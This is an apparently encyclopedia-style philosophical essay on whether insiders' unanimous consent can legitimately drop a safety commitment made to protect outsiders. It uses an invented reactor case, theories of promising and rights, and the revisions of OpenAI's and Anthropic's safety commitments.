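# Can insiders' consent legitimize abandoning a safety mission meant to protect outsiders?

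## What it means for insiders to agree to drop a commitment made for outsiders

Some organisations begin with a safety mission, a stated commitment to limit their own conduct in order to protect outsiders. A chemical firm may limit how hard it runs a dangerous plant, or a laboratory may promise not to build certain machines until it can control them. Outsiders are people whom the organisation's conduct can harm but who have no vote in its decisions, including people not yet born. Insiders are the founders, employees, directors and investors, whose agreement counts under the organisation's rules. When the commitment becomes burdensome, the insiders may agree to weaken or drop it, sometimes unanimously and in good faith. The ethics of promising, trust law, stakeholder theory and democratic theory all bear on whether their agreement can make that change legitimate, but they point to different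 answers.

This question has come up at two AI companies. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Euronews (2026) reported that the operating principles OpenAI published in 2026 contain no such offer. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its policy of halting development if its models outran its safeguards. People disagree about the motives and wording in both cases, so it is easier to start with an invented one.

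### The reactor above the town

A chemical company has pledged to the town below it never to run its reactor above a set pressure. Lifting that limit raises profit by $20 million a year, but it also raises the yearly chance of a leak that kills 3,000 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The company's 200 employees and 10 investors all know these figures and agree to lift the limit, without anyone asking the town's 50,000 residents.

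Expected deaths rise from 0.03 a year to 3. If only residents would die and all of them face the same risk, each resident's yearly chance of dying this way rises from about 1 in 1.7 million to about 1 in 17,000. The company gains roughly $6.7 million for each additional expected death. If the insiders split the money evenly, each gets about $95,000 a year. They will probably never see the harm, because the chance of no such leak over thirty years at the higher pressure is still about 97%.

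The insiders' consent is about as valid as consent can be. Nobody lied to them or pressured them, and no outvoted minority has a grievance. If something is wrong with the change, the problem must be in the limits of what their consent can authorize.

### Consent as a power over one's own claims

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 2009) compares consent to magic because a mere nod can remove a barrier in someone else's way. The standard terms for explaining how consent does this come from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines them. A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A has a *power* if and only if A can change her own or another person's claims, duties and other such entitlements. If A has no such power over B's entitlements, B has an *immunity* against A.

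Consent is the use of a power to waive a claim. A neighbour who invites you in waives his claim that you stay off his land, and you no longer have a duty to him to stay off it. Ownership also comes with an immunity, so only you can waive your claim that other people leave your computer alone.

An employee who works beside the reactor has a claim that the company not expose her to extra danger, and she plausibly waives that claim when she votes to lift the limit. Her vote cancels the company's duty to her but not any duty it has to residents, just as one patient's signature on a consent form doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on another patient. Even when 210 people vote this way, each waives only their own claim, and the residents' claims, if they have any, are unchanged.

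The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes at length, held that people have powers to change rights and duties because having those powers is valuable. For individuals, the value is control over their own lives, which is a good reason to let the employee waive her own protection but not a stranger's. Raz added, however, that powers held by institutions need a somewhat different explanation, so the insiders may still have a case. Some people do hold power over others' claims, as when parents consent to surgery for small children or a state expropriates property over the owner's objection. The rule that nobody can waive another person's claim is therefore a default with exceptions, and anyone who relies on the insiders' vote has to explain where a power over the residents' claims would come from.

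The insiders could also argue that the residents have no claim to waive. Many harms wrong nobody. If the company closed the plant, the town's cafés would lose their lunch trade, but few people think the company would need the café owners' consent. Perhaps the pledge gave the residents no claim either, because it only stated how the company meant to behave. This reply is stronger than it first looks, but it addresses only one of two claims the residents may have. The first would come from the pledge. The second, a claim against being exposed to a serious risk of death for someone else's profit, would exist even without the pledge. The insiders might be entitled to end the first claim and still wrong the town by raising the pressure.

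### Three things "legitimate" can mean

A defender who calls the vote legitimate may mean that it was legally valid, because the company followed its own articles and broke no statute. Or the defender may mean that people accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) attributes this second sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The issue between insiders and outsiders concerns a third sense, moral authorisation. A change is legitimate in this sense if the people who made it had the moral standing to make it, whether or not it was lawful or wise.

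The reactor vote could pass the first two tests and fail the third. Company law may well allow it. Everyone who voted accepted it, though they are 0.4% of the 50,210 people it affects, and the town may accept it too if nobody mentions the new odds. Weber's third source of belief helps explain why people so easily confuse the senses of legitimacy. People trust correct procedure, so a properly minuted vote produces acceptance, which insiders may then be tempted to offer as proof of standing. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber largely on this point, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate.

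Having the standing to decide is also different from deciding well. John Rawls thought institutions could be legitimate but unjust, and Philip Pettit allows that a state could impose a just order illegitimately. Suppose the company offered the residents its whole gain, $400 each per year, and they accepted with full knowledge of the risk. That might be a terrible bargain, but there is a good case that it was theirs to make. If instead the pressure limit had never protected anyone, lifting it would do no harm, but the insiders might still lack the standing to lift it alone.

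### Abandoning, revising and reinterpreting

If the company lifts the limit for profit and the risk rises a hundredfold, it abandons the mission. A change is milder if engineers fit a thicker vessel and a faster relief valve, and the company then raises the pressure while the chance of a deadly leak stays at 1 in 100,000. The company has then revised the means and kept the protection, although a strict reader will object that the pledge to the town was about pressure, not odds. The company could also leave the wording alone but decide that "pressure" means the daily average, so that peaks no longer count. Such a reinterpretation needs no vote and can raise the danger as much as open abandonment would.

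Trust law has long dealt with the first of these boundaries. Ryan (2023) explains in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* that American courts use one doctrine, cy-près, to change the material purpose of a charitable trust and another, equitable deviation, to change its administrative terms. Sarah Waldeck, reviewing Ryan's work on more than 1,300 cases for the legal journal Jotwell, reports that judges often confuse the two. They seldom apply cy-près to administrative details, but are far more likely to apply deviation to terms that fix the trust's purpose, which lets them avoid asking whether the donor had a broader charitable aim that the change would serve. Insiders who stand to gain $95,000 a year have more reason than judges, who have no financial stake in the answer, to call a change of purpose a change of means.

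The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, is about the same boundary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a normal revision of "a living document" and a move to more realistic commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, credited the company with announcing the change before it needed it, but argued that it had abandoned commitments and broken promises people had relied on.

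Whether Anthropic abandoned its mission or only revised it depends largely on how the mission is described. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, describes the company's earlier policy as a commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. The company now argues that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It abandoned the mission if that mission was to keep its own models acceptably safe, but revised only the means if the mission was to lower the world's risk from AI. The wider description is so broad that nearly any change can count as a means to it, just as the chemical company could claim that its real mission had always been a thriving town. For the pause itself, "abandoned" still seems the more accurate word. Pausing was the rule in the second version, although a clause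 thezvi quotes allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. In the new text, the firm commitments to delay apply only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures of their own.

OpenAI's mission statement is harder to classify. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the company's tax filings and found that in the one for 2024 it cut the statement from several sentences to one, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The cut removed the word "safely", which Fortune (2026) found in every earlier filing. An insider can argue that the commitment to safety survives, because an unsafe system would benefit nobody. That may be right, but outsiders now have less text to hold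 the company to.

Reinterpreting a commitment tends to draw less notice than changing its text. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up progress dramatically but other factors were slowing it, so that the overall pace stayed level. It did so openly by amending the policy and recording the change. But the policy also makes a single officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", while a change to the text needs the board's approval.

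### Where the commitment sits

What the insiders can undo also depends on the form of the company's pledge. If the chief executive read it aloud at a town meeting, it would be a promise, and it appears that the company would owe it to the people who received it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that promissory duties, unlike the duty not to harm, are owed only to the people one has promised. OpenAI's Charter uses the language of a promise ("we commit") but names no recipient.

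If the founders instead wrote the limit into the company's articles as a purpose, it would appear to bind how the directors use their powers as long as the clause remains in force. Public benefit corporations have such a purpose. They are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the owners' returns, the interests of affected people and a stated public benefit.

A founder could also have put the land and the reactor in a trust whose terms required the pressure to be kept down. Such terms appear to attach to the assets themselves, and so bind whoever comes to manage them.

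Last, the limit might appear only in the operating manual. A company policy appears to bind the staff until the people in charge of it change it. Anthropic's policy, which the company calls a "voluntary framework", is of this type. The chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission.

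One commitment can take several of these forms at once, and the authority to change one form does not include the authority to change the others. The chemical company can rewrite its manual whenever it likes, but doing so does not cancel anything the chief executive promised at the town meeting.

### Five judgments on the vote

Five positions compete to say what the insiders' agreement achieved.

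- On the view that a company's members may change its mission, the vote is legitimate, because the commitment was the company's own and everyone with a say in the company agreed to end it.
- On the view that only those who were promised can release a promise, the vote is illegitimate, because the company made its pledge to the town and the town has not let it off.
- On the view that insiders hold a protective mission on trust, the vote is illegitimate, because they were looking after the limit for the residents' benefit and gave it up for their own.
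- On the view that people put at risk must have a say, the vote is illegitimate, and would be so without any pledge, because 50,000 people had no part in a decision that multiplied their danger by a hundred.
- On the view that changed circumstances and not consent justify a change, the vote settles nothing either way, and the change is illegitimate because the reactor is as dangerous as it was on the day of the pledge and only the price of keeping the limit has come into view.

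## The case that a company's members may change its mission

People who defend the reactor vote point out that the company chose the pressure limit itself. No law required it, and keeping it costs the company $20 million a year. If everyone who took on the limit now agrees to drop it, the defenders don't see who else has standing to object. Writers from Thomas Hobbes to Milton Friedman offer arguments for this view, though several of them were writing about kings, churches and national debts.

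### A resolution you made to yourself

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a sovereign doesn't have to obey the laws it makes. It can repeal any law that troubles it whenever it likes, so it is already free of that law. He wrote that nobody can be bound to himself, "because he that can bind, can release".

Suppose a company adopted the pressure limit purely as a rule for itself. It then owes the duty to itself, which makes it both debtor and creditor. A creditor can forgive a debt at any time, so the company can cancel the duty whenever it chooses. The insiders betray nobody by lifting the limit, just as you betray nobody by giving up a resolution to run every morning. The same goes for a village that bans bonfires on its green and later lifts the ban, because the people who lift it are the ones who will breathe the smoke.

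Hobbes's conclusion, however, was about a person "bound to himselfe onely", and the company made its pledge to the town. If the founders had only written the limit in a private notebook, the insiders could cross it out without breaking a promise to the town, although the residents might still have a claim against the danger itself. The comparison with a sovereign doesn't help the insiders either. Hobbes's sovereign can repeal a law that protects one subject from another because he represents the whole commonwealth, while the company's board represents 210 people and none of the residents.

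The argument also implies that the limit was never a commitment to anyone, even on the day the company announced it, which is more than most defenders would want to claim. If the limit was only ever a resolution, the company was wrong to present it to the town as a commitment. It can't benefit from the trust people give a company that has bound itself and later say it was always free to change course.

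### What members owe one another

A company is many people, though, and they can bind one another even if none of them can bind himself. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains this with the idea of a joint commitment, which people form when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all and all of them know that the others have done so. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) argues that they then have obligations to one another, and that each needs the others' concurrence to leave early. If two friends set out to row across a lake, one can't stop halfway just because she has changed her mind. But if both would rather go home, they can turn back without either letting the other down.

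A defender of the vote can treat the safety mission in the same way. The founders, employees and investors committed themselves together to running a safe plant, so they can end that commitment together. This argument improves on the one from Hobbes because it explains how the mission could bind anyone. A shift manager who secretly raised the pressure would have betrayed his colleagues, but if they all agree to raise it, none of them has grounds to complain.

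On Gilbert's account, if one engineer refuses, the other 209 can't free themselves by outvoting her unless she had earlier agreed to majority rule. James Madison made the same point about whole societies in a 1790 letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He wrote that the majority's power to bind the minority comes from a compact, and that before people make that compact "unanimity was necessary". Most employees probably accept the company's decision rules when they sign their contracts, but an engineer who took the job because of the pressure limit might doubt that her acceptance covered abolishing it.

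Everyone at the chemical company agreed, so the insiders have released one another. Whether they needed anyone else's agreement depends on who was party to the commitment. If the residents had dropped their opposition to the plant's permit in return for the limit, they would have openly joined the commitment, and the company would need their agreement to end it. If they only listened at the town meeting, they were probably not parties to a joint commitment. The company could still owe them something because it made them a promise, and the insiders can't cancel that obligation by releasing one another.

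*The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* describes how unexpected events can also dissolve joint commitments without anyone's agreement. That would matter if something had happened to the reactor or the town, but here the insiders just wanted the money.

### The company as a web of contracts

Economists have a different reason for leaving the mission to insiders. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) treated the firm as a legal fiction that stands for a set of contracts among the individuals who deal with it. *Against Corporate Contractualism*, a critique on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports more than 12,000 citations in legal scholarship to this "nexus of contracts" and the related model of managers as the owners' agents.

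If a company is nothing more than its contracts, its mission is one of their terms, and the people who made those contracts can agree to change it. Anyone outside the contracts can rely on the general law, which makes companies pay for the harm they do. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel thought outsiders would usually benefit, not just be compensated for harm. In a 1991 book that Kovvali (2023) quotes, they wrote that maximizing investors' profits "automatically" helps the other groups around a company, because "each party to a transaction is better off". They also argued that shareholders should have the vote because they have a reason to decide carefully. Creditors have fixed claims and employees generally negotiate their pay in advance, so shareholders, who are paid last, gain or lose when a decision turns out unusually well or badly.

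The best-known statement of the view is by the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) describes a corporate executive as the agent of the owners, with a duty to run the business as they wish. Usually they want to make money, but Friedman allowed that people might set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, and the manager would then have to serve that purpose. In either case, the people who set up the corporation choose its purpose. In Friedman's view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do either. By the same reasoning, a plant manager who kept the pressure low against the owners' wishes would be taxing them $20 million a year. Friedman did not object to individual proprietors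 making sacrifices with their own money. He thought private enterprise lets people do good, "but only at their own expense".

The charge of taxation holds only if the owners are free to spend the $20 million as they like. A manager who pays the electricity bill isn't taxing the owners, because the company owes the money. Likewise, if the pledge created an obligation to the town, the manager who keeps the limit is meeting that obligation. Friedman's doctrine doesn't rule out such an obligation, and his own conditions suggest there might be one. He required executives to compete without "deception or fraud" and to respect "ethical custom" as well as the law, and keeping one's word is among the most settled ethical customs.

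The idea of a firm as a web of contracts doesn't exclude the residents either. Jensen and Meckling saw little sense in distinguishing what is inside a firm from what is outside it. A binding agreement with the town would be another contract in the web, and insiders couldn't change it alone. In *A Contractarian Approach to Stakeholder Primacy*, Macey and Robertson (2026) use a contractual approach to ask when companies should be able to rank a group higher than existing law does. One of their examples is ranking involuntary creditors, who would include people the company has injured, ahead of its lenders. So the theory can accommodate a lasting commitment to outsiders. But if the town has no contract, it isn't "party to a transaction", and Easterbrook and Fischel's assurance doesn't cover it.

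The town then has to depend on the general law. According to Elhauge's *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), the standard view in law and economics is that managers should maximize profits because legal sanctions "do or can" redress the harm businesses inflict on others. In the reactor case, it matters a great deal whether sanctions actually do this or only could. Suppose a court would award $10 million for each death. The higher pressure adds 2.97 expected deaths a year, so expected damages would be $29.7 million, more than the $20 million gain. If the company had to pay in full, its owners would keep the limit out of self-interest, and the town would hardly need a pledge.

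But a leak that kills 3,000 people would cause $30 billion in damages. If the company is worth $500 million, it will pay at most that much and go bankrupt, and its shareholders will lose only what they invested. Raising the pressure then adds only about $495,000 a year to the company's expected losses, roughly a fortieth of what it gains. The company would need about $20 billion in assets or insurance before the expected damages outweighed the profit. So even if shareholders are the last to be paid from the company's income, residents bear most of the loss from a leak.

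A regulator could solve this by capping the pressure, and then the insiders' vote would change nothing. Friedman would say that the residents should campaign for that cap. He thought the market rests on unanimity, in which everyone who cooperates benefits "or they need not participate", and he accepted that politics has to take over where unanimity isn't feasible. The residents can't opt out of a leak. Sending them to the legislature is a fair answer when the hazard is familiar and the people in danger can vote on it, but a much weaker one when the hazard is new or some of those people are not yet born. Organisations tend to adopt safety missions in these latter conditions, because a pledge adds little where the law already requires the same thing.

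Elhauge rejects the standard view as a description of the law and as a recommendation. He argues that the law already gives managers considerable discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest. That discretion would let the chemical company's board either keep the limit or drop it. Socially minded shareholders might also vote to keep it, but the town would then be relying on their goodwill.

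### Founders and their successors

A company can outlive its founders. An employee hired thirty years after they made the pledge might reasonably ask why it should bind her, when the few people who made it have retired or died and were guessing about a reactor they had barely begun to run.

In *Fondation*, his 1757 entry for the *Encyclopédie*, the French economist and statesman Anne Robert Jacques Turgot criticized foundations, funds that donors set aside for a purpose in perpetuity. He argued that founders rarely foresee the effects of their gifts, that their successors lose the original zeal, and that society's needs change. He pointed out that Europe was still full of leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared. He denied that short-sighted individuals had any right to bind later generations "to their capricious wills."

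In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", who may use it and enjoy its fruits during their lifetimes. He calculated from a table of deaths that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could stop the living majority from using it. He also applied the principle to old gifts, including land given in perpetuity to hospitals and colleges. John Stuart Mill, in work collected in *Essays on Economics and Society* (1967), likewise held that the state may redirect old endowments to present public needs, particularly education.

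These writers make a good case that somebody must be able to change an old mission. A pressure rule for a type of vessel that no one uses any more protects nobody, and keeping it out of respect for the founder would be absurd. But they give the power to public authorities rather than to insiders. Turgot gave it to the government, acting with the church in religious matters; Jefferson to the legislature of the day; and Mill to the state. Trust law, through cy-près, gives a similar power to courts. Turgot distrusted the people who ran foundations. He thought that useless foundations survived partly because "there are always men who profit by them", and that inspectors would join in any abuse that paid. His test was public utility, and the reactor vote does badly on it because the mission still has the town's 50,000 residents to protect, whereas the leper hospitals had no lepers left.

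Jefferson's principle doesn't help the insiders much either. The residents are among the living too, and he objected to one generation leaving its debts to the next. The insiders do something close to that if they take the profit now and leave the danger to children born later in the town. He also distinguished whole generations from individuals, who remain subject to the laws of their society. Those laws may require an heir to pay a dead man's debts, and a company's new managers look more like heirs than like a new nation. Even his nineteen-year limit may not have run out. OpenAI's Charter was eight years old when the company published principles without the old offer to stop competing, so it had eleven years left.

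Madison replied that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. He argued that people who benefit from improvements the dead made must carry out the wishes that accompanied them. The chemical company's present insiders inherited a working plant and perhaps the town's goodwill. If the pledge helped the founders win that goodwill, it is hard to see how their successors can keep the goodwill and discard the pledge. Madison also argued that people tacitly assent to established rules when they don't object to them. Employees and investors who joined after the pledge knew about the limit, and an investor who paid less for her shares because of it would receive a windfall if it were removed.

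The argument about founders shows that a founder's wishes have no permanent authority, but the residents' complaint doesn't depend on those wishes. They object because the company made them a promise, and it is still the same company even if different people now work there.

### Whether strictness deters pledges

The defenders can grant much of this and still object that it creates a bad incentive. Suppose a second plant across the river has always run at the higher pressure, and its owners never pledged anything. The defenders say it owes the town no more than the law requires. The first company keeps its limit for ten years and then lifts it. It has spared the town about 30 expected deaths compared with the second plant, yet people accuse only the first company of betrayal. Other boards will notice, and their lawyers will tell them to promise nothing, so a town that insists on holding companies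 to their pledges may get fewer pledges.

This worry is serious, but it depends on equating declining to make a promise with breaking one. A neighbour who says she can't look after your children tonight has done nothing wrong. If she agrees and then goes home at ten, she has wronged you, even though you had three hours out that you wouldn't otherwise have had, because you went out relying on her word that she would stay. The second company hasn't broken a promise, though it may still be wronging the residents by exposing them to so much danger.

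The defenders' calculation may also be wrong. It compares the pledge with ten years of high pressure, which is right only if the residents would otherwise have had no protection. Suppose they had been campaigning for a legal cap and would have won, but stopped because the company's pledge seemed to make it unnecessary. Without the pledge, they would have had a limit that the insiders couldn't vote away. In that case, the pledge saved nobody during the ten years, and each year of high pressure afterwards causes about three expected deaths that the cap would have prevented.

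A company that isn't sure it can keep a limit can also honestly tell the town that it runs the reactor at low pressure and intends to continue, but may change its mind. Strictness about promises only discourages the company from asking the town to count on more than it is willing to guarantee. A pledge that insiders can drop once it becomes expensive is of little use to the residents anyway, since they need it most when it is expensive to keep.

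Some good pledges would probably still never be made. A cautious board that would have kept its limit for thirty years might pledge nothing, for fear of the one year in which it couldn't. How harshly people treat companies that withdraw should depend partly on how often this happens. The town could reasonably treat a company that gave years of warning and paid for the residents' own safety measures less harshly than one that raised the pressure overnight.

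## The case that only those who were promised can release the promise

If you promise a friend a lift home and then decide you'd rather stay at the party, only your friend can release you from the promise. You can't release yourself, and neither can the ten other guests who want you to stay. The same rule counts against the reactor vote, because the insiders can't release the company on the town's behalf. This argument is convincing if the company made the promise to the town, but less convincing if it made the promise to somebody else for the town's benefit, or to nobody in particular.

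### Why release belongs to the promisee

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, but they mostly agree that only the person who was promised can release the promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a promisee gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other person's will on a specific matter. David Owens thinks people often want this authority for its own sake, not only because it helps them plan. If you promise me a lift, for example, I can hold you to it or release you, even without a good reason.

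Murphy (2025) credits Joseph Raz with first developing the view behind this, that a promise binds because the promisor has used a power to bind himself. Raz thought this power valuable because it helps people cooperate and depend on one another. It would give them little help if promisors could cancel at will. Murphy prefers an account that descends from David Hume, who thought promising was a human convention, but a convention that let promisors excuse themselves would be no more useful. The two accounts differ more over whom a broken promise wrongs. *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, a review of Owens's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the point that breaking a promise "wrongs the promisee in particular" and doesn't just damage a useful institution. If the company breaks its word, the town has a complaint that other people who want to be able to trust companies do not.

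T. M. Scanlon's account of promising starts from the assurance a promise gives. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn 2021) sets out Scanlon's Principle F in full. The principle applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do x, knows that B wants to be assured of this, and aims to give that assurance. A must also have good reason to think the attempt succeeded, and both must understand what is going on. Without some special justification, A must then do x "unless B consents to x's not being done". If the company set out to reassure the residents and succeeded, the residents are B, and the investors' consent does not satisfy the clause. An assurance the residents wanted is enough, even if they did not change their plans because of it.

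Stephen Darwall argues that someone you owe a duty, such as a promisee, has the standing to demand that you fulfill it and to hold you to account if you don't. He also thinks that anyone, as a member of the moral community, may demand that people do what morality requires. A stranger who reads about the reactor vote can therefore condemn it, but she can't release the company, because the promise wasn't made to her. The promise wasn't made to the insiders either, so they can't release the company, and unlike the stranger, they profit from the vote.

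Scanlon's phrase "special justification" allows exceptions. Lewinsohn lists the ones Scanlon gave, which include emergencies, promises made under threat and promises to do something immoral. The list doesn't include promises that have merely become expensive to keep.

### What the company has to have said

A person can reassure someone without making a promise. In Lewinsohn's main example, Jacob's father is losing sleep over the thought that his son may enlist. Jacob tells him not to worry, explaining that he thinks the war is wrong, has shin splints, and plans to go to college with the love of his life. Then the relationship ends, Jacob learns of boots that would protect his legs, and the enemy kills a friend of his, so he prepares to enlist. Jacob appears to meet every condition of Principle F, but Lewinsohn argues that he doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, whereas he would if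 he had promised to.

The chemical company's chief executive could have reassured the town in the same way, by telling the meeting that nobody needed to worry about high pressure because it wore out the valves and the company had no customers for the extra output. If customers later turned up, the residents could call her a poor forecaster, but they could not accuse her of breaking a promise. By Owens's test, a speaker promises only if she means to take on an obligation by what she says. A company that pledges never to exceed a pressure easily passes that test, because it would be odd to pledge "never" if it only meant to describe its current incentives.

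The insiders could grant that the company took on an obligation to the town and still claim the right to end it. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, compares an obligation to a lock. With a promise, only the promisee holds a key. In what Molina calls a commitment, the person under the obligation holds one too. In one example, Paula and John agree to be sexually faithful. While the agreement lasts, John has a claim on Paula's fidelity and can blame her for an affair, but she can end her obligation at any time by telling him that she wants to. Molina thinks people need such obligations because they want to owe one another things without giving up control of their lives.

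If the reactor pledge was such a commitment, the company could end it without the town's agreement. But it would still have to tell the town, so even on this generous reading it would wrong the residents by secretly voting to exceed the pressure limit and then doing so. The reading also fits the reactor case poorly. Paula's second key protects her authority over her own sexual life, and fidelity she no longer wants to give may not be worth much to John, whereas a pressure limit protects the residents just as well when the company resents it.

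### A promise to one person for another's benefit

Suppose instead that the company made the pledge to its ten investors and never spoke to the town. The investors had asked for the pledge because they didn't want to profit from a plant that might kill people.

Hart discussed a similar case, in which a man gets another man's promise to look after his aged mother while he is away. The mother will benefit if the promise is kept and may come to harm if it isn't, but Hart held that the right belongs to the son, who can demand that the other man look after her or let him off. If Hart is correct, the investors are in the son's position and the town is in the mother's. When all ten investors agree to lift the limit, they release the company, and the residents have no complaint based on that promise.

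This seems hard on the mother, but the alternative has a problem, which *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan 2005) illustrates with an example. Suppose you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100. If your sister has a claim because she benefits, then it seems her child does too, since she plans to spend the money on the child. The number of people you owe the £100 must have some limit. Hart's theory sets one by giving the right to whoever controls the duty. Full control is the power to waive the duty, to enforce it after a breach, and to waive compensation. Of the three, only your brother has these powers.

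But Hart's limit excludes too many people. A woman in a coma can't control anyone's duties, yet everyone still has a duty to her not to assault her. Sreenivasan thinks this objection is fatal to the pure control theory. The objection matters for safety missions because outsiders include babies and, eventually, people not yet born, who can't waive or enforce a duty.

Other philosophers therefore tie rights to interests. Matthew Kramer proposes that someone holds a claim if proof of her loss would be enough to show that the duty was broken. Your sister passes this test because proof that you never paid her would establish the breach, while proof that her child got no present would not. The residents also pass, because proof that the company had exposed them to a pressure above the limit would show that it broke its pledge. A café owner's lost trade would not show this. Sreenivasan replies that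 your sister's loss never proves a breach on its own, because your brother might have waived the duty, as the investors have in the reactor case.

Raz required more than a benefit for someone to have a right. On his account, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to a duty. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2024), a set of course notes on his work, says that rights "are not simply shadows of duties" but have to justify them. Your sister's child probably fails this test, while a resident's interest in not dying in a leak seems strong enough to pass it. But the resident's interest would be just as strong if the company had never pledged anything. So Raz's test supports the residents' separate claim against being endangered better than it supports a claim under a promise to somebody else.

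Sreenivasan's own theory combines control and interests. In its simplest version, you have a claim if you can waive the duty, or if you lack that power only because lacking it is better for you overall. The comatose woman keeps her claims, and your sister normally has none. The residents would ordinarily have no claim under the promise to the investors. Sreenivasan considers two refinements that could change this result. A beneficiary may have a claim if she has the power to enforce the duty, even if someone else can waive it. She may also have one if someone else holds the power of waiver for her sake, as a parent does for a child. If the investors held their power of release for the residents' sake, the residents would have a claim, and investors who gave up the limit for $95,000 a year each would be misusing that power.

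Two more recent theories focus less on who benefits from a duty or controls it, and more on how people relate to each other. Leif Wenar connects claims to what people want in a particular role, such as patient or promisee. Residents, as residents, surely want the limit kept, but one still has to show that the company has a duty to them in that role. Cruft (2022), in *On Rights, Human Rights, and Property*, describes rights as duties governed by "addressive" norms, which concern how people should think in the first and second person. Roughly, the company would owe the limit to the residents if it ought to think of them as "you", and if each resident who is able to ought to think of the limit as due to "me". This could hold even though the investors' names are on the pledge. Bowen (2021), in *Addressing the Addressive Theory of Rights*, criticizes the first-person requirement in particular.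 That requirement would be awkward here too, since many residents may never have heard of a promise the company made to its investors.

### Wronged without having held a right

Nicolas Cornell thinks the mother and the son may each have something. *The Puzzle of the Beneficiary's Bargain* (Cornell 2015) starts from a puzzle in contract law. A woman hires a taxi driver to fetch her parents from the airport, and the parents then separately pay him to promise them the same ride. If they already had a right to the ride, it is unclear what they bought.

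Courts have divided over such cases. In a 2005 case, two oil companies hired a boat operator to carry a contractor's workers to offshore rigs, but the operator refused to take them until the contractor signed a separate agreement with it. The court held that the operator's promise to the contractor was a genuine exchange, even though the operator already owed the oil companies the same trips. In a 1986 case, a pipe manufacturer signed away some of its rights to cash checks it was already owed, and the court declined to enforce that agreement.

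The same puzzle arises in the reactor case if, after the company has made its promise to the investors, the town offers it $1 million to make the same promise directly to the town. The town would surely gain something by paying, at least the power to refuse when the company asked for a release, which until then only the investors had. That is some evidence that the residents had no right to the limit before they paid. Cornell concludes more broadly that liability for breaking a contract doesn't have to rest on anyone's right to performance.

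In another article from 2015, which Scott Hershovitz reviewed for Jotwell, Cornell argued that people can be wronged when no right of theirs was breached. In one of his examples, a Maine case, a physical therapist hypnotized a young woman to treat jaw pain. Her father said that the hypnosis gave her false memories and led her to accuse him of sexual abuse. The court dismissed his suit because the therapist owed duties of care only to the patient. Cornell agrees that the father had no right to a say in her treatment but thinks the therapist wronged him and may owe him an apology. On his account, rights determine who can demand something in advance, while wrongs determine who has special standing to complain afterwards. So if the company broke its promise to the investors and the reactor leaked, an injured resident could complain that it had wronged her, although she could never have insisted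 on the limit herself.

Hershovitz objects that this would count too many people as wronged. He imagines a therapist who carelessly reveals one patient's history of abuse to another. The second patient comes to believe, falsely, that her own father abused her, and the father, driving to see his lawyer, hits a child. Nobody would say the therapist wronged the child. The objection has less force in the reactor case, because the limit was meant to prevent leaks that kill residents.

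Cornell's argument has a different weakness here. It protects beneficiaries when a company breaks its promise, but offers them little protection when the promisee releases the company. The father's complaint depends on the hypnosis having been wrong. If the investors release the company, running the reactor at higher pressure no longer breaks the promise to them, so there is no breach that could wrong the residents. Any wrong to the residents would have to come from something else, perhaps the danger itself or the investors' reasons for agreeing.

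### Four wordings of the pledge

A small difference in wording can therefore change whose agreement the company needs. The table shows who can release the company from the obligation the pledge created. It doesn't cover any claim the residents have against the danger itself.

| The company makes the pledge to | Hart and Owens | Scanlon | Raz | Sreenivasan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its investors | The investors | The investors, and any residents it also meant to reassure | The investors, but not for any duty that residents' interests justify | The investors, unless they hold the power for the residents' sake |
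| its employees | The employees | The employees, and any residents it also meant to reassure | The employees, with the same exception | The employees, except for protections they are better off unable to waive |
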